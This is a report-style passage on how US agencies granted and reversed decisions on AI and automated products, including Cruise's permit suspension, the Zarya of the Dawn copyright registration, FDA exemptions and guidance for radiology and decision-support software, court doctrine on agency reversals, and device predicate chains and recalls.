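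In a companion order suspending Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver, the California DMV (2023) went further, saying that the omission itself put the public at risk because the DMV could not properly evaluate the cars if the company left out facts. To get its permits back, Cruise had to fix and test the software and explain why it had not shared complete data at first.

The California DMV did learn something about the product. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems and updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. But the DMV does not seem to have changed its view of driverless cars in general, since its orders did not affect Waymo. It also announced the same day that Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver.

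It is hard to know whether the DMV would have suspended the permits if Cruise's account on October 3 had included the dragging. After the two collisions in August, the department had only asked Cruise to shrink its fleet, which suggests the omission contributed to the suspension. But the October crash was the most severe in Cruise's history, and the department might well have stopped the cars sooner if it had known all the facts.

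### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Its best argument against intent was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on October 3 and shown it to city officials. Hiding the dragging from the DMV alone would have made little sense, because the other agencies could tell the DMV about it, as one eventually did.

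The same report contains some evidence on the other side. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. This is secondhand, and relief that nobody noticed does not prove there was a plan. Still, the lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors and relied heavily on what employees remembered. SFist (2024) reported in June that the CPUC had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

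That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA. It was charged with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), so prosecutors would not pursue the charge if the company kept to the terms.

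The admission concerns a written report, so it does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's view of the October 3 meetings. But the firm had also found no proof of intent in Cruise's dealings with NHTSA, and had blamed the incomplete reports largely on lawyers who left the work to a paralegal. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a charge that requires intent.

Cruise had already paid two other penalties. It first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000, and a commission judge asked it to explain why it should not pay more. In June 2024 it settled for $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024). NHTSA had discovered the omissions by comparing the reports with video it had requested from Cruise (SFist, 2024).

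The three penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million Cruise paid the pedestrian in a settlement. They were probably also small compared with the cost of losing the permits. Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets two days after the suspension and cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to San Francisco. The suspension was not the only cause, since General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

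NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations. By then the agency had a fuller count of conflicts with pedestrians than at the start, but Cruise itself had identified the reports. The 1,113 reports included five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

### Was the approval a mistake?

On one reading, the commission's approval was reasonable and Cruise's deceit undid it. The commission followed its published rules, and there is no evidence so far that Cruise gave it false data before the vote. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its past crash reports and added necessary details to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Cruise did this review itself, but the result does not suggest that many crashes were hidden.

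This reading attributes too much to the omission. Cruise withheld the information nearly eight weeks after the vote. One of the DMV's two grounds was a flaw in the car, and complete honesty on October 3 would have removed only the other.

The second reading is that the commission had warnings and set them aside. City Attorney David Chiu was only partly right when he said that the suspension "vindicates" the city's safety concerns. The city had warned mostly about cars that stopped and blocked the road, but this car did harm by moving when it should have stayed still. Refusing Cruise permission to charge fares would not have kept the car off Market Street either, because Cruise could already offer free driverless rides there at that hour, and the car had no passenger. A smaller fleet would have made any crash less likely, but the DMV had already halved the fleet in August.

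The city had a stronger argument about data. The commission wanted "rigorous, non-anecdotal" evidence, but it had not required the companies to report unplanned stops, so the city had to count 911 calls. Cruise had also claimed confidentiality for its quarterly reports, so the city received only redacted versions. The commission admitted that its reporting requirements might not be enough to reveal safety problems as they emerged, and that near misses could be an early sign of serious problems. It began work on better reporting but let the paid service expand in the meantime. Better data might not have predicted the dragging, but they would have given the commission a sounder basis for calling Cruise's record good. The commission could have allowed the expansion in stages while it collected those data.

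### A grant and a halt from two agencies

The commission approved a service in August that the DMV halted in October, partly because the two agencies were asking different questions. The person injured in the crash was outside the car, but when Cruise telephoned the commission about it, the analyst's questions focused on whether anyone had been riding inside. That was a natural concern for an agency that licenses passenger services.

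This division of work left the city without a good place to take its complaint. The city asked the commission to limit the fleet, and the commission answered that the DMV had authority over whether the cars could operate safely. The DMV obtained a limit only after the August collisions. The commission's position was also a little inconsistent. It wrote of passenger safety and public safety that "we cannot have one without the other", but then approved the service mainly on the basis of a passenger safety plan.

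Having more than one agency has advantages. Several had spoken to Cruise about the crash, so the DMV could learn from another agency what Cruise had not told it. A single regulator that had seen the same incomplete video might have taken longer to find out.

Strictly speaking, only the DMV reversed its own decision, by suspending permits it had granted. The commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day, KQED reported, but that followed automatically from the DMV's order, so the commission did not have to decide whether its August vote had been a mistake. In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. That proceeding concerned incomplete information and misleading public statements, not whether the service should have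 expanded.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*: a grant made without knowing about the AI

Cruise withheld information after it had its permits, and the agencies always knew they were dealing with driverless cars. An applicant can also leave out a fact before the agency decides, so that the agency doesn't know AI is involved. In September 2022, the US Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic by Kristina Kashtanova. Registration is an official record of a copyright claim, and the office generally relies on the facts in the application.

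Kashtanova had written the text but made the pictures with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts. The application did not mention Midjourney. The office soon learned about it from Kashtanova's social media posts, and warned in October that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show why it should stand.

On February 21, 2023, the office told Kashtanova's lawyer that it would replace the registration with a narrower one, covering the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The office reasoned that people who use Midjourney cannot predict what image a prompt will produce, so Kashtanova did not have enough control over the pictures to be their author. It added that it would have excluded the pictures from the start if it had known how Kashtanova made them.

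This was a reversal for Kashtanova, because the same office first registered the whole comic and then excluded the pictures. But the first registration was probably not a decision about AI. As far as the examiner knew, a person had written and drawn the comic, so it qualified. The office had already taken a position on machine-made pictures in February 2022, when its review board refused to register an image that Stephen Thaler, the owner of DABUS, said an AI had created autonomously. The 2023 decision extended that position to pictures generated from a person's many prompts, and did not contradict any earlier reasoning about AI.

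The best argument against this view is that the word "Midjourney" appeared on the comic's cover next to Kashtanova's name. The office answered that the word alone did not show that an AI had made the pictures. This is plausible, since Midjourney had opened to the public only that July. If the examiner had recognized the name and registered the pictures anyway, the registration would have been a decision about AI. South Africa's patent office had less excuse for overlooking the question, because Thaler's application named an AI as the inventor.

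There is also little sign that Kashtanova meant to deceive anyone. The form did not ask about AI, and Kashtanova discussed Midjourney openly online. In March 2023 the office told applicants to disclose AI-generated material and to exclude it from their claims if it was more than trivial. When an applicant discloses such material, the examiner now has to decide what the human contributed, but the office still depends on applicants to disclose it.

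## When the government changes and the facts do not

California's DMV and the Copyright Office changed their answers after finding out something that an applicant had left out. Agencies also change their answers when nobody has found out anything, but an election has put new people in charge. The political explanation of such a reversal has four premises:

1. the facts about the product are the same as before;
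2. the statute is the same;
3. the officials are new, and a new president chose their leaders;
4. the answer is now the opposite.

When a new government reverses a decision and the facts have not changed, the reason may be politics, but the new officials may also have noticed a real mistake that their predecessors made. This made it hard to tell whether the USPTO was changing policy or correcting a legal error when it withdrew its inventorship guidance. One test is what happens when the old party returns to power. The old answer should return if politics decides the question, while the new answer should survive if it corrected a mistake.

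### Whether an election should change the answer

Suppose two officials agree on every fact about a kind of diagnostic software. Both expect that exempting it from review would spare 300 patients a late diagnosis, because good products would reach hospitals sooner. Both also expect it would cause 200 late diagnoses, because some bad products would get through. The first official grants the exemption because fewer patients would get a late diagnosis overall. The second refuses because she thinks the government owes more to patients harmed by a bad product than to those who wait for a good one.

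The two officials disagree about how to weigh access against risk, though neither has made a mistake about medicine. Voters can reasonably expect that choice to depend on whom they elected. If an agency gave the same answer after every election, its staff would be making that choice instead.

One argument against such reversals is that Congress has already done part of the weighing of cost against safety. The FDA may exempt a class II device only if other controls give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness without 510(k) review. An official who thinks that reviews cost too much can't grant an exemption for that reason alone. Frequent reversals are also expensive for companies, which may need years to develop a product and can't plan around the next election. And because the statute requires a finding about safety, officials who want a certain answer for political reasons have a motive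 to present it as one, and voters then can't tell that the choice was political.

These arguments apply to different parts of a decision. Assurance is a matter of degree, so elected officials have some room to decide how much is enough, but not to decide what the evidence shows. Courts may still ask them to justify a change in how much assurance they require.

### The proposal of January 2021

Federal officials have considered three times, under two presidents, whether to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review. Some of this software marks possible lesions on a scan, some assesses how suspicious a lesion looks, and some, called triage software, alerts radiologists to scans that may be urgent.

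The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, gave the first answer on January 15, 2021, five days before President Trump left office. During the pandemic, the FDA had stopped enforcing parts of the 510(k) requirement for many devices so that hospitals could get them quickly. Trump had told agencies to consider making such changes permanent. HHS identified 184 device types that were covered by the relaxed policies and would normally need clearance. It then searched for reports on each type from the ten years to November 2020 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse-event reports.

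HHS proposed to exempt 84 of these types permanently, 34 because MAUDE had no reports about them and 50 because it had no reports of deaths. The list included six categories of radiology AI. Five had no reports, and the sixth had one, about a malfunction. The devices ranged from electronic stethoscopes to air purifiers, and according to the FDA Law Blog, they had only the pandemic policy in common.

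HHS also made an economic case. It estimated that preparing a 510(k) submission costs between $100,000 and $4 million. The total came to 91 device types, including seven types of medical glove that it was exempting immediately. If one new company entered each market, those companies would together save between $9.1 million and $364 million. HHS pointed out that companies already in a market may like the requirement because it keeps competitors out. It added that FDA reviewers could spend more time on innovative devices if they had fewer simple ones to check.

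An elected government may care about reasons like these more than its predecessor did. But under the statute, these reasons could not justify an exemption unless review was also unnecessary for safety and effectiveness. To show that it was unnecessary, HHS relied entirely on MAUDE counts.

### Why few reports do not show that a device is safe

The Biden administration put the proposal on hold when it froze pending regulations on its first day, according to Morgan Lewis' *Biden Administration Halts Proposal to Exempt Some Class II Devices* (2021). On April 16, HHS and the FDA withdrew it. They explained that a count of reports can't show how often a device causes harm. Many people who could report a problem never do, nobody has verified that the device caused the reported events, and the database does not record how often anyone uses the device. A type of device may have no reports just because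 few hospitals own one.

The count is even less informative about effectiveness. HHS and the FDA said, for example, that inaccurate readings from seizure monitors and other instruments can lead doctors to make the wrong decision without anyone filing a report.

Radiology AI has the same problem. Suppose a program checks 100,000 mammograms a year, of which 500 show a cancer. Its maker says it finds 450 of these cancers, but it finds only 400. Radiologists will notice some of the extra 50 missed cancers themselves. The other patients may learn about their cancer a year or two later, and they will have little reason to suspect the software, which seemed to be working normally. MAUDE could still contain no reports. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned in its comments on a later proposal that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" for this reason.

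HHS also compared reports from before and after the FDA relaxed its requirements during the pandemic. But the later period lasted less than a year, while the earlier one lasted more than nine. A device type with one report in nine years would probably have none in the next ten months, whether or not anybody was reviewing new products. Many of the relaxed policies also only allowed makers to modify devices that the FDA had already cleared, so the comparison provided little evidence about devices that nobody had ever reviewed.

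Some of the mistakes were more basic. One device type stayed on the list because it had no reports of deaths, although it had 73 other reports, 52 of them about injuries. HHS also gave that device the wrong name. HHS listed an oxygenator twice, each time with the wrong product code, and some entries were too confused for readers to tell which device HHS meant. The list also included a ventilator for home use. One of the 84 types had never been classified, although the provision HHS was using applies only to class II.

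HHS and the FDA found no evidence that anyone at HHS had consulted or even told the FDA before publishing the proposal. They considered this a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the law makes the health secretary responsible for carrying out the device statute "through" the FDA's commissioner.

The withdrawal fits all four premises of the political explanation. Lawyers expected it as soon as the government changed. Hogan Lovells' *HHS proposal to exempt medical devices from 510(k) process halted* called it unlikely that the new administration would pursue the plan, and the firm was still filing 510(k) submissions for many of the devices on the list. However, the reasons HHS and the FDA gave in April did not depend on weighing access against risk differently, since a count that ignores injuries is a poor measure of safety under any president. The review began mainly because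 staff and leaders in the FDA's device center had pointed out problems and dozens of people had written in with questions.

The election probably still mattered. The statute gave HHS 120 days to make a final decision, and the officials who had written the proposal without the FDA might have finished it the same way. The FDA's objections were as sound in January as in April, but by April the department was willing to listen to them.

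### The Harrison.ai petition

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that October Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA for an exemption. The petition covered the same six categories of software as the 2021 list. Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the petition built on the proposal from the first Trump administration and appealed to the goal of a "try-first" culture for AI in American industry. The company evidently thought the change of government would help.

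Its main argument was that the burden of US clearance limits access, because it often leads companies that sell broad products elsewhere to seek clearance for only a few narrow uses. Harrison.ai, for example, describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 findings in chest X-rays and brain scans. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* estimates that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, which may be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

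The petition was much more careful than the 2021 proposal. Only a company that already had a 510(k) clearance for similar software could use the exemption, and a clearance for triage software would count only toward more triage software. The FDA's existing special controls would still apply. The American College of Radiology (2026) listed the controls that the petition would add:

- the company must have a plan for monitoring the software's performance after sale;
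- users must be able to export the AI's results;
- the instructions must be available inside the software;
- the company may supply only sites that train their staff on the device, and the main users must be able to interpret the images without it.

As FDA (2025) explained in its notice asking for comments, the law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the agency does not answer it within 180 days. An administration that wanted the exemption could therefore have obtained it by leaving the petition unanswered until the deadline, which would have fallen around April 20, 2026.

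Instead the FDA refused on April 1, in a 16-page letter. It doubted that radiologists would reliably notice when the software went wrong, and it did not accept one clearance as a reason to trust a company's next product. It wrote that a clearance may not even show that a company is proficient in the methods it used for the cleared device. Software that finds lesions needs different tests from software that scores a lesion the radiologist has already found, and experience with one kind of scan may not carry over to another. RSNA had made the same point in its comments, arguing that a company with a good program for mammograms has not shown that it can make one that finds lung nodules.

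The FDA's other main objection, according to Carey, was that the petition gave it no way to evaluate companies' monitoring plans. Under the petition, each company would judge how risky its own product was and decide what monitoring was proportionate. The radiologists' college worried that the work of checking the software would fall on hospitals and clinics. A large hospital may be able to test a program on its own patients, but a small practice usually has to trust the manufacturer, and nobody pays either of them for the testing.

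The FDA also noted that it had put every submission in one category of software on hold, and took this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes. Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. For example, the FDA may require studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software, when testing the software alone would be cheaper and might be informative enough. The college had some sympathy for this argument, at least where users can read the images themselves.

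The holds don't show which of them is right. It would help to know how often a hold led a company to fix its software and how often it only led to more paperwork. Harrison.ai also complains that the FDA does not systematically track how often companies drop findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. Either way, the holds are a problem for the petition, because later submissions should have gone more smoothly if the first clearance had taught companies how to satisfy the FDA.

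### What the refusal does to the political explanation

The table shows the three answers.

| Date | President | Who answered | Exempt radiology AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2021 | Trump | HHS, apparently without the FDA | Yes, as a proposal |
| April 16, 2021 | Biden | HHS and the FDA | No |
| April 1, 2026 | Trump | The FDA | No, even with added safeguards |

If the president's party decided the question, the third answer should have matched the first. The third answer is also a firmer rejection than it looks, because the 2026 petition asked for less than HHS had proposed in 2021. An agency could reject a broad exemption and then accept a narrow one with safeguards without contradicting itself, but it is hard to see how the FDA could reject this petition and still accept the 2021 proposal.

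Whether the FDA took part is a better predictor. It did not take part in January 2021, when the answer was yes, but it did in the other two cases. This suggests that the first answer was the exception, made by a few officials at the end of a term, and that the April reversal mostly restored the earlier policy. Makers of radiology AI had to file 510(k) submissions throughout.

Three answers are a small sample, and politics could still explain them. The second Trump administration may have wanted the exemption but thought it was not worth a fight, since most of the 48 comments on the petition opposed it. Or it may not have wanted to be seen doing a favor for one company. However, the administration was generally willing to exempt devices. In early 2026 the FDA proposed exempting other class II types, including blood pressure cuffs and containers for used needles, and RAPS's *FDA to exempt five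 more unclassified devices from premarket notification* reported on similar plans for devices that have no class.

The device makers' trade association, AdvaMed (2026), supported most of the proposed class II exemptions. But it asked the FDA to keep reviewing inflatable sleeves that prevent blood clots, partly because an exemption might let in low-quality competitors. HHS had warned about this motive in 2021. AdvaMed also had a medical reason, since a sleeve that doesn't work can leave a patient with a fatal clot.

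Within a few months, under the same president, the FDA favored exemptions for some simple devices and refused one for AI. The four exemption factors explain this better than politics does. How a blood pressure cuff has to work is well established, but the FDA did not think that was true of new software for finding cancer.

### Software that recommends a single treatment

The political explanation does better with clinical decision support, which is software that helps doctors and nurses to make decisions about a patient. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

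1. it does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment;
2. it displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. it supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

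Radiology AI fails the first criterion because it analyzes images. For most other software, the argument is about the third and fourth.

In September 2022, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment, the FDA published final guidance that read the third criterion narrowly. A program that compared a patient's records with the guidelines for treating pneumonia could meet the criterion if it gave the doctor a list of suitable antibiotics. If it named only one, the FDA considered this a specific directive rather than a recommendation, so the program was a medical device. A program that calculated a patient's risk of having a particular disease also failed the criterion. The FDA was worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. It thought this was more likely when the software gave a single answer or the doctor was in a hurry.

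Critics replied that Congress had written nothing about how many options the software must offer. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The fourth criterion already deals with doctors who rely too much on software, so it is not obvious why the third should too. Under the FDA's reading, if only one antibiotic is safe for a patient with several allergies, a developer might also have to list a worse option to stay outside the agency's authority.

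The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, this time without asking for comments first. It said it does not intend to enforce medical device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The program that names the one safe antibiotic could therefore go on sale without clearance. If two antibiotics were equally suitable and the program picked one, the new policy would not cover it.

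Lawyers disagree about whether this was a real shift. The argument that it was is that some products that would have needed clearance in 2025 no longer do in practice, and developers no longer have to pad their lists with options that no doctor should choose. On the other side, the four criteria have not changed, software that analyzes images is still a device, and the exception applies only when there is one appropriate option. A company also has to be confident that there is only one, which doctors may dispute. The FDA can also withdraw a policy of not enforcing the law as easily as it announced it.

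The shift seems real but small, and it looks more like a policy choice than a legal correction. If the FDA had decided that the critics were right about the statute, it could have declared that software with a single recommendation is not a device. Instead, it only promised not to enforce the law against some of that software. The premises of the political explanation hold here, except that the FDA changed its answer only partly rather than reversing it. The critics had been making their case since the previous administration, so politics may explain the timing of the FDA's action in 2026 better than it explains the argument itself.

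The FDA has been more cautious about generative AI. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). AI is also among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026).

### Blood pressure on a wristband

The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. The 2016 law also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimates the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness, but the FDA answered that measuring blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device and needed authorization.

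Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, a wearable that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if it meets certain conditions, including that the maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. The guidance did not automatically clear WHOOP's feature, but the FDA dropped the broad argument it had made in its warning letter. The agency changed its position within six months under the same government, with Trump's appointees in charge both times.

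## Why some early decisions are hard to undo

The FDA dropped its argument about WHOOP's wristband within six months. In contrast, it approved the first software for finding cancers on mammograms in 1998 and left that approval in place after two large studies found that such software did not help. An agency may never change a decision because the decision was right, because nobody checked it, or because it had become too hard to undo.

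People rely on a decision when they invest or make plans because they expect it to stand. For example, British applicants relied on the patent office's guidance when they narrowed their claims to satisfy *Aerotel*. If enough people rely on a decision, it can become locked in, meaning the authority keeps it even though it would decide differently if starting again.

Suppose an agency clears a diagnostic program and then learns that replacing it would bring benefits worth $30 million. If the agency learns this in the first year, when few hospitals use the program, switching would cost them $10 million, so the agency reverses its decision. If it learns this in the fifth year, when most hospitals have organized their work around the program, switching would cost $50 million, so the agency lets the decision stand. That may be the best choice by then, because switching would cost more than the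 benefits are worth. But someone who counted only reversals could not tell this decision from one that had been right all along.

A decision that nobody has acted on is much easier to withdraw. The January 2021 proposal to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review never took effect, so no company was selling software that relied on the exemption.

### What courts ask of an agency that changes its mind

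Federal courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a case about car safety, the Supreme Court explained how this standard applies when an agency reverses itself. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, starting with 1982 models. It expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and assumed that about 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, however, carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, rescinded the rule that October, nine months after President Reagan took office, because it no longer expected enough benefit to justify the cost.

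The Supreme Court set the rescission aside in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). It held that an agency removing a rule, like one making a rule, must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed because it never considered requiring airbags alone. Problems with detachable belts could justify no longer accepting those belts, but NHTSA had given no reason for dropping airbags too. Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly, since they stay fastened unless the passenger detaches them.

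Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough on the belts. He connected its change of view to the election of a president from a different party and called this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing the costs and benefits of a rule, within the limits set by Congress. But he agreed with the majority about the airbags, so even in his view, an agency still had to consider an obvious alternative after an election.

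The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words in broadcasts, but later decided that even one could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and has good reasons for the new policy. It does not have to prove that these reasons are better than those for the old policy. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

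In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that an agency must consider whether people have relied on a policy before ending it. The department had ended DACA, a program that let about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The government argued that nobody could rely on a temporary permission. The court replied that the time limit might make the reliance weaker but did not excuse the department from considering it. The department had to assess whether people had relied on the program and how much that mattered, then weigh it against the reasons for ending the program. It could still have ended DACA after doing so.

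In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court added a preliminary question, which is whether the agency had a position to change. The FDA had refused to authorize flavored e-cigarettes, and the makers complained that it hadn't used the criteria in its guidance. A federal appeals court agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the appeals court had treated vague guidance full of caveats as a definite position, according to the National Law Review. The Supreme Court returned the case to the appeals court to apply the correct test for whether an agency's error is harmless, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025).

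The same ruling limits what counts as reliance. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the court's statement that a belief about how an agency will probably use its "enforcement discretion" is not a serious reliance interest. Companies that rely on the FDA's non-enforcement policy for software recommending a single treatment might therefore have little ground to challenge a reversal in court. People in DACA were in a stronger position because the government had approved each of them individually and given them permission to work.

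#### Which of these demands apply to guidance

Agencies can usually change guidance without the public comment needed for a rule, but the FDA is a partial exception. A separate statute requires it to seek public comment before applying significant new guidance, unless that is not feasible or appropriate.

The duty to give reasons and consider reliance can apply to guidance too, as it did with DACA, which began with a memorandum rather than a rule. But a court can generally review only a final action with legal consequences, and much guidance has none until the agency applies it to someone. The e-cigarette makers, for example, challenged the refusals of their own applications. An applicant who wants to challenge the USPTO's 2025 inventorship notice may likewise have to wait until an examiner rejects a claim. The notice would probably pass the test in *Fox*, since the office openly withdrew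 its earlier guidance and gave a legal reason.

For forty years before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, so a new administration could replace one reasonable reading with another. Since that decision, judges must decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. An early reading can therefore be harder to change, because courts may give a new one less weight and may already have ruled on the question.

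Agencies keep more freedom on matters of fact and policy. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* describes the e-cigarette ruling as a reminder that courts still defer to agencies on such matters. *Loper Bright* is about statutes, so it does not directly cover NHTSA's reading of "driver", a word the agency had defined in its own regulations.

### A clearance that the FDA could not take back

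There is an additional obstacle to undoing decisions on medical devices. In December 2008, the FDA cleared the Collagen Scaffold, a surgical mesh made by ReGen for repairing knee cartilage. The mesh contained no AI, but most medical AI reaches the market through the same 510(k) process. The FDA had rejected ReGen's earlier submissions, and the agency's reviewers recommended rejecting this one too. The head of the FDA's device center cleared it after an outside panel found it as safe and effective as the earlier devices it was compared with.

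Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that lobbying by politicians had influenced the review. An internal investigation found several departures from normal procedure, and a new team of reviewers concluded that the mesh was not equivalent to its predicates, none of which had been used in a weight-bearing joint such as the knee. In March 2011 the FDA rescinded the clearance, which forced the mesh off the market, and ReGen went bankrupt.

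In *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held, two to one, that the FDA could not rescind a device's clearance under its general power to reconsider its decisions. The FDA had argued that an agency with the power to decide also has the power to reconsider. But Congress had provided a procedure for changing a device's class, with public notice and comments. A device that loses its clearance falls back into class III, so rescinding the clearance changed its class without that procedure. The majority thought the procedure was worth the trouble because comments help prevent mistakes and ensure that companies are treated fairly.

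Judge Pillard, dissenting, pointed out that the FDA had not needed public comments to clear the mesh. She saw no sign that Congress wanted to require them before the agency could correct a clearance it should never have given. The procedure for changing a device's class also refers to "new information", whereas the FDA was saying that it had misjudged the information it already had.

The dissenting judge's reading seems better suited to honest mistakes, because the majority's makes a clearance easier to give than to take back. But ReGen's bankruptcy shows the harm a quick rescission can do to a small company. The court ruling in its favor came three and a half years after the bankruptcy, too late to help. The majority also thought that the FDA could still act fairly quickly. Congress had simplified the procedure in 2012, although the FDA must still publish a proposal, consult a panel and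 consider comments.

The court left open whether the FDA may rescind a clearance that a company obtained through fraud or other misconduct. It said the misconduct would have to involve a clear legal or ethical violation, and that lobbying by members of Congress was not one. A company that hid failed tests of its AI from the FDA might therefore have less protection than ReGen did.

### From wrist fractures to breast cancer

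According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the choice of predicate determines a new product's class, its special controls and the information its maker must supply. A chain of predicates often starts with a De Novo device and then grows in three steps:

1. A second company names the first device as its predicate and argues that its own product has the same intended use.
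2. It shows either that the two have the same technological characteristics or that its product is as safe and effective despite the differences.
3. The FDA clears the second product, which a third company can then name as its predicate.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 AI programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritize disease. All 67 triage programs descended from a single De Novo device. The 25 programs that diagnose disease, some of which also locate it, descended from two others. One of these was OsteoDetect, which looks for wrist fractures. In November 2018, the FDA cleared Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, with OsteoDetect as its predicate. The makers of eight later breast cancer programs claimed equivalence to Transpara. In another branch, the maker of a program for detecting collapsed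 lungs claimed equivalence to one for broken bones.

The FDA defines the device type broadly, as software that helps to find and characterize "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings". Under a description that general, a program that finds fractures and one that finds tumors have the same intended use, even though the conditions are very different. The important early decision was therefore the definition, and each later clearance followed naturally from it.

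Transpara reached the market on evidence about breast cancer, not on a fracture study. The FDA's records, reposted by Innolitics, show that 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without its help. With it, their average accuracy rose modestly in this laboratory test, from 0.866 to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Still, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in the evidence for one device pass to the next in the chain, because the 510(k) process does not require proof that patients do better. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from devices without AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, objects that the FDA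 now assesses neural networks through pathways designed for catheters and leg braces.

The chains also grow quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and 97% of the predicates had come through the 510(k) process. At that pace, a chain could grow by four devices within ten years. Companies have good reason to extend a chain rather than start a new one, because the median 510(k) review took 151 days and the median De Novo review took 372.

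These chains make a decision harder to undo because each clearance stands on its own. If the FDA took OsteoDetect off the market, new applicants could no longer use it as a predicate, but Transpara and its descendants would keep their clearances unless the FDA showed that something was wrong with them too. However, most predicates have few direct successors. Almarie and colleagues counted 141 different predicates for the 2024 devices, and only 14 of them served more than one device, so a mistake about one product would not usually affect the whole market.

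### What a recall does and doesn't undo

A company can fix or remove a faulty device through a recall, which is much quicker than changing the device's class. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database for recalls of 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls.

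Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Some devices were recalled many times, and about 97% of devices had no recall in their first year.

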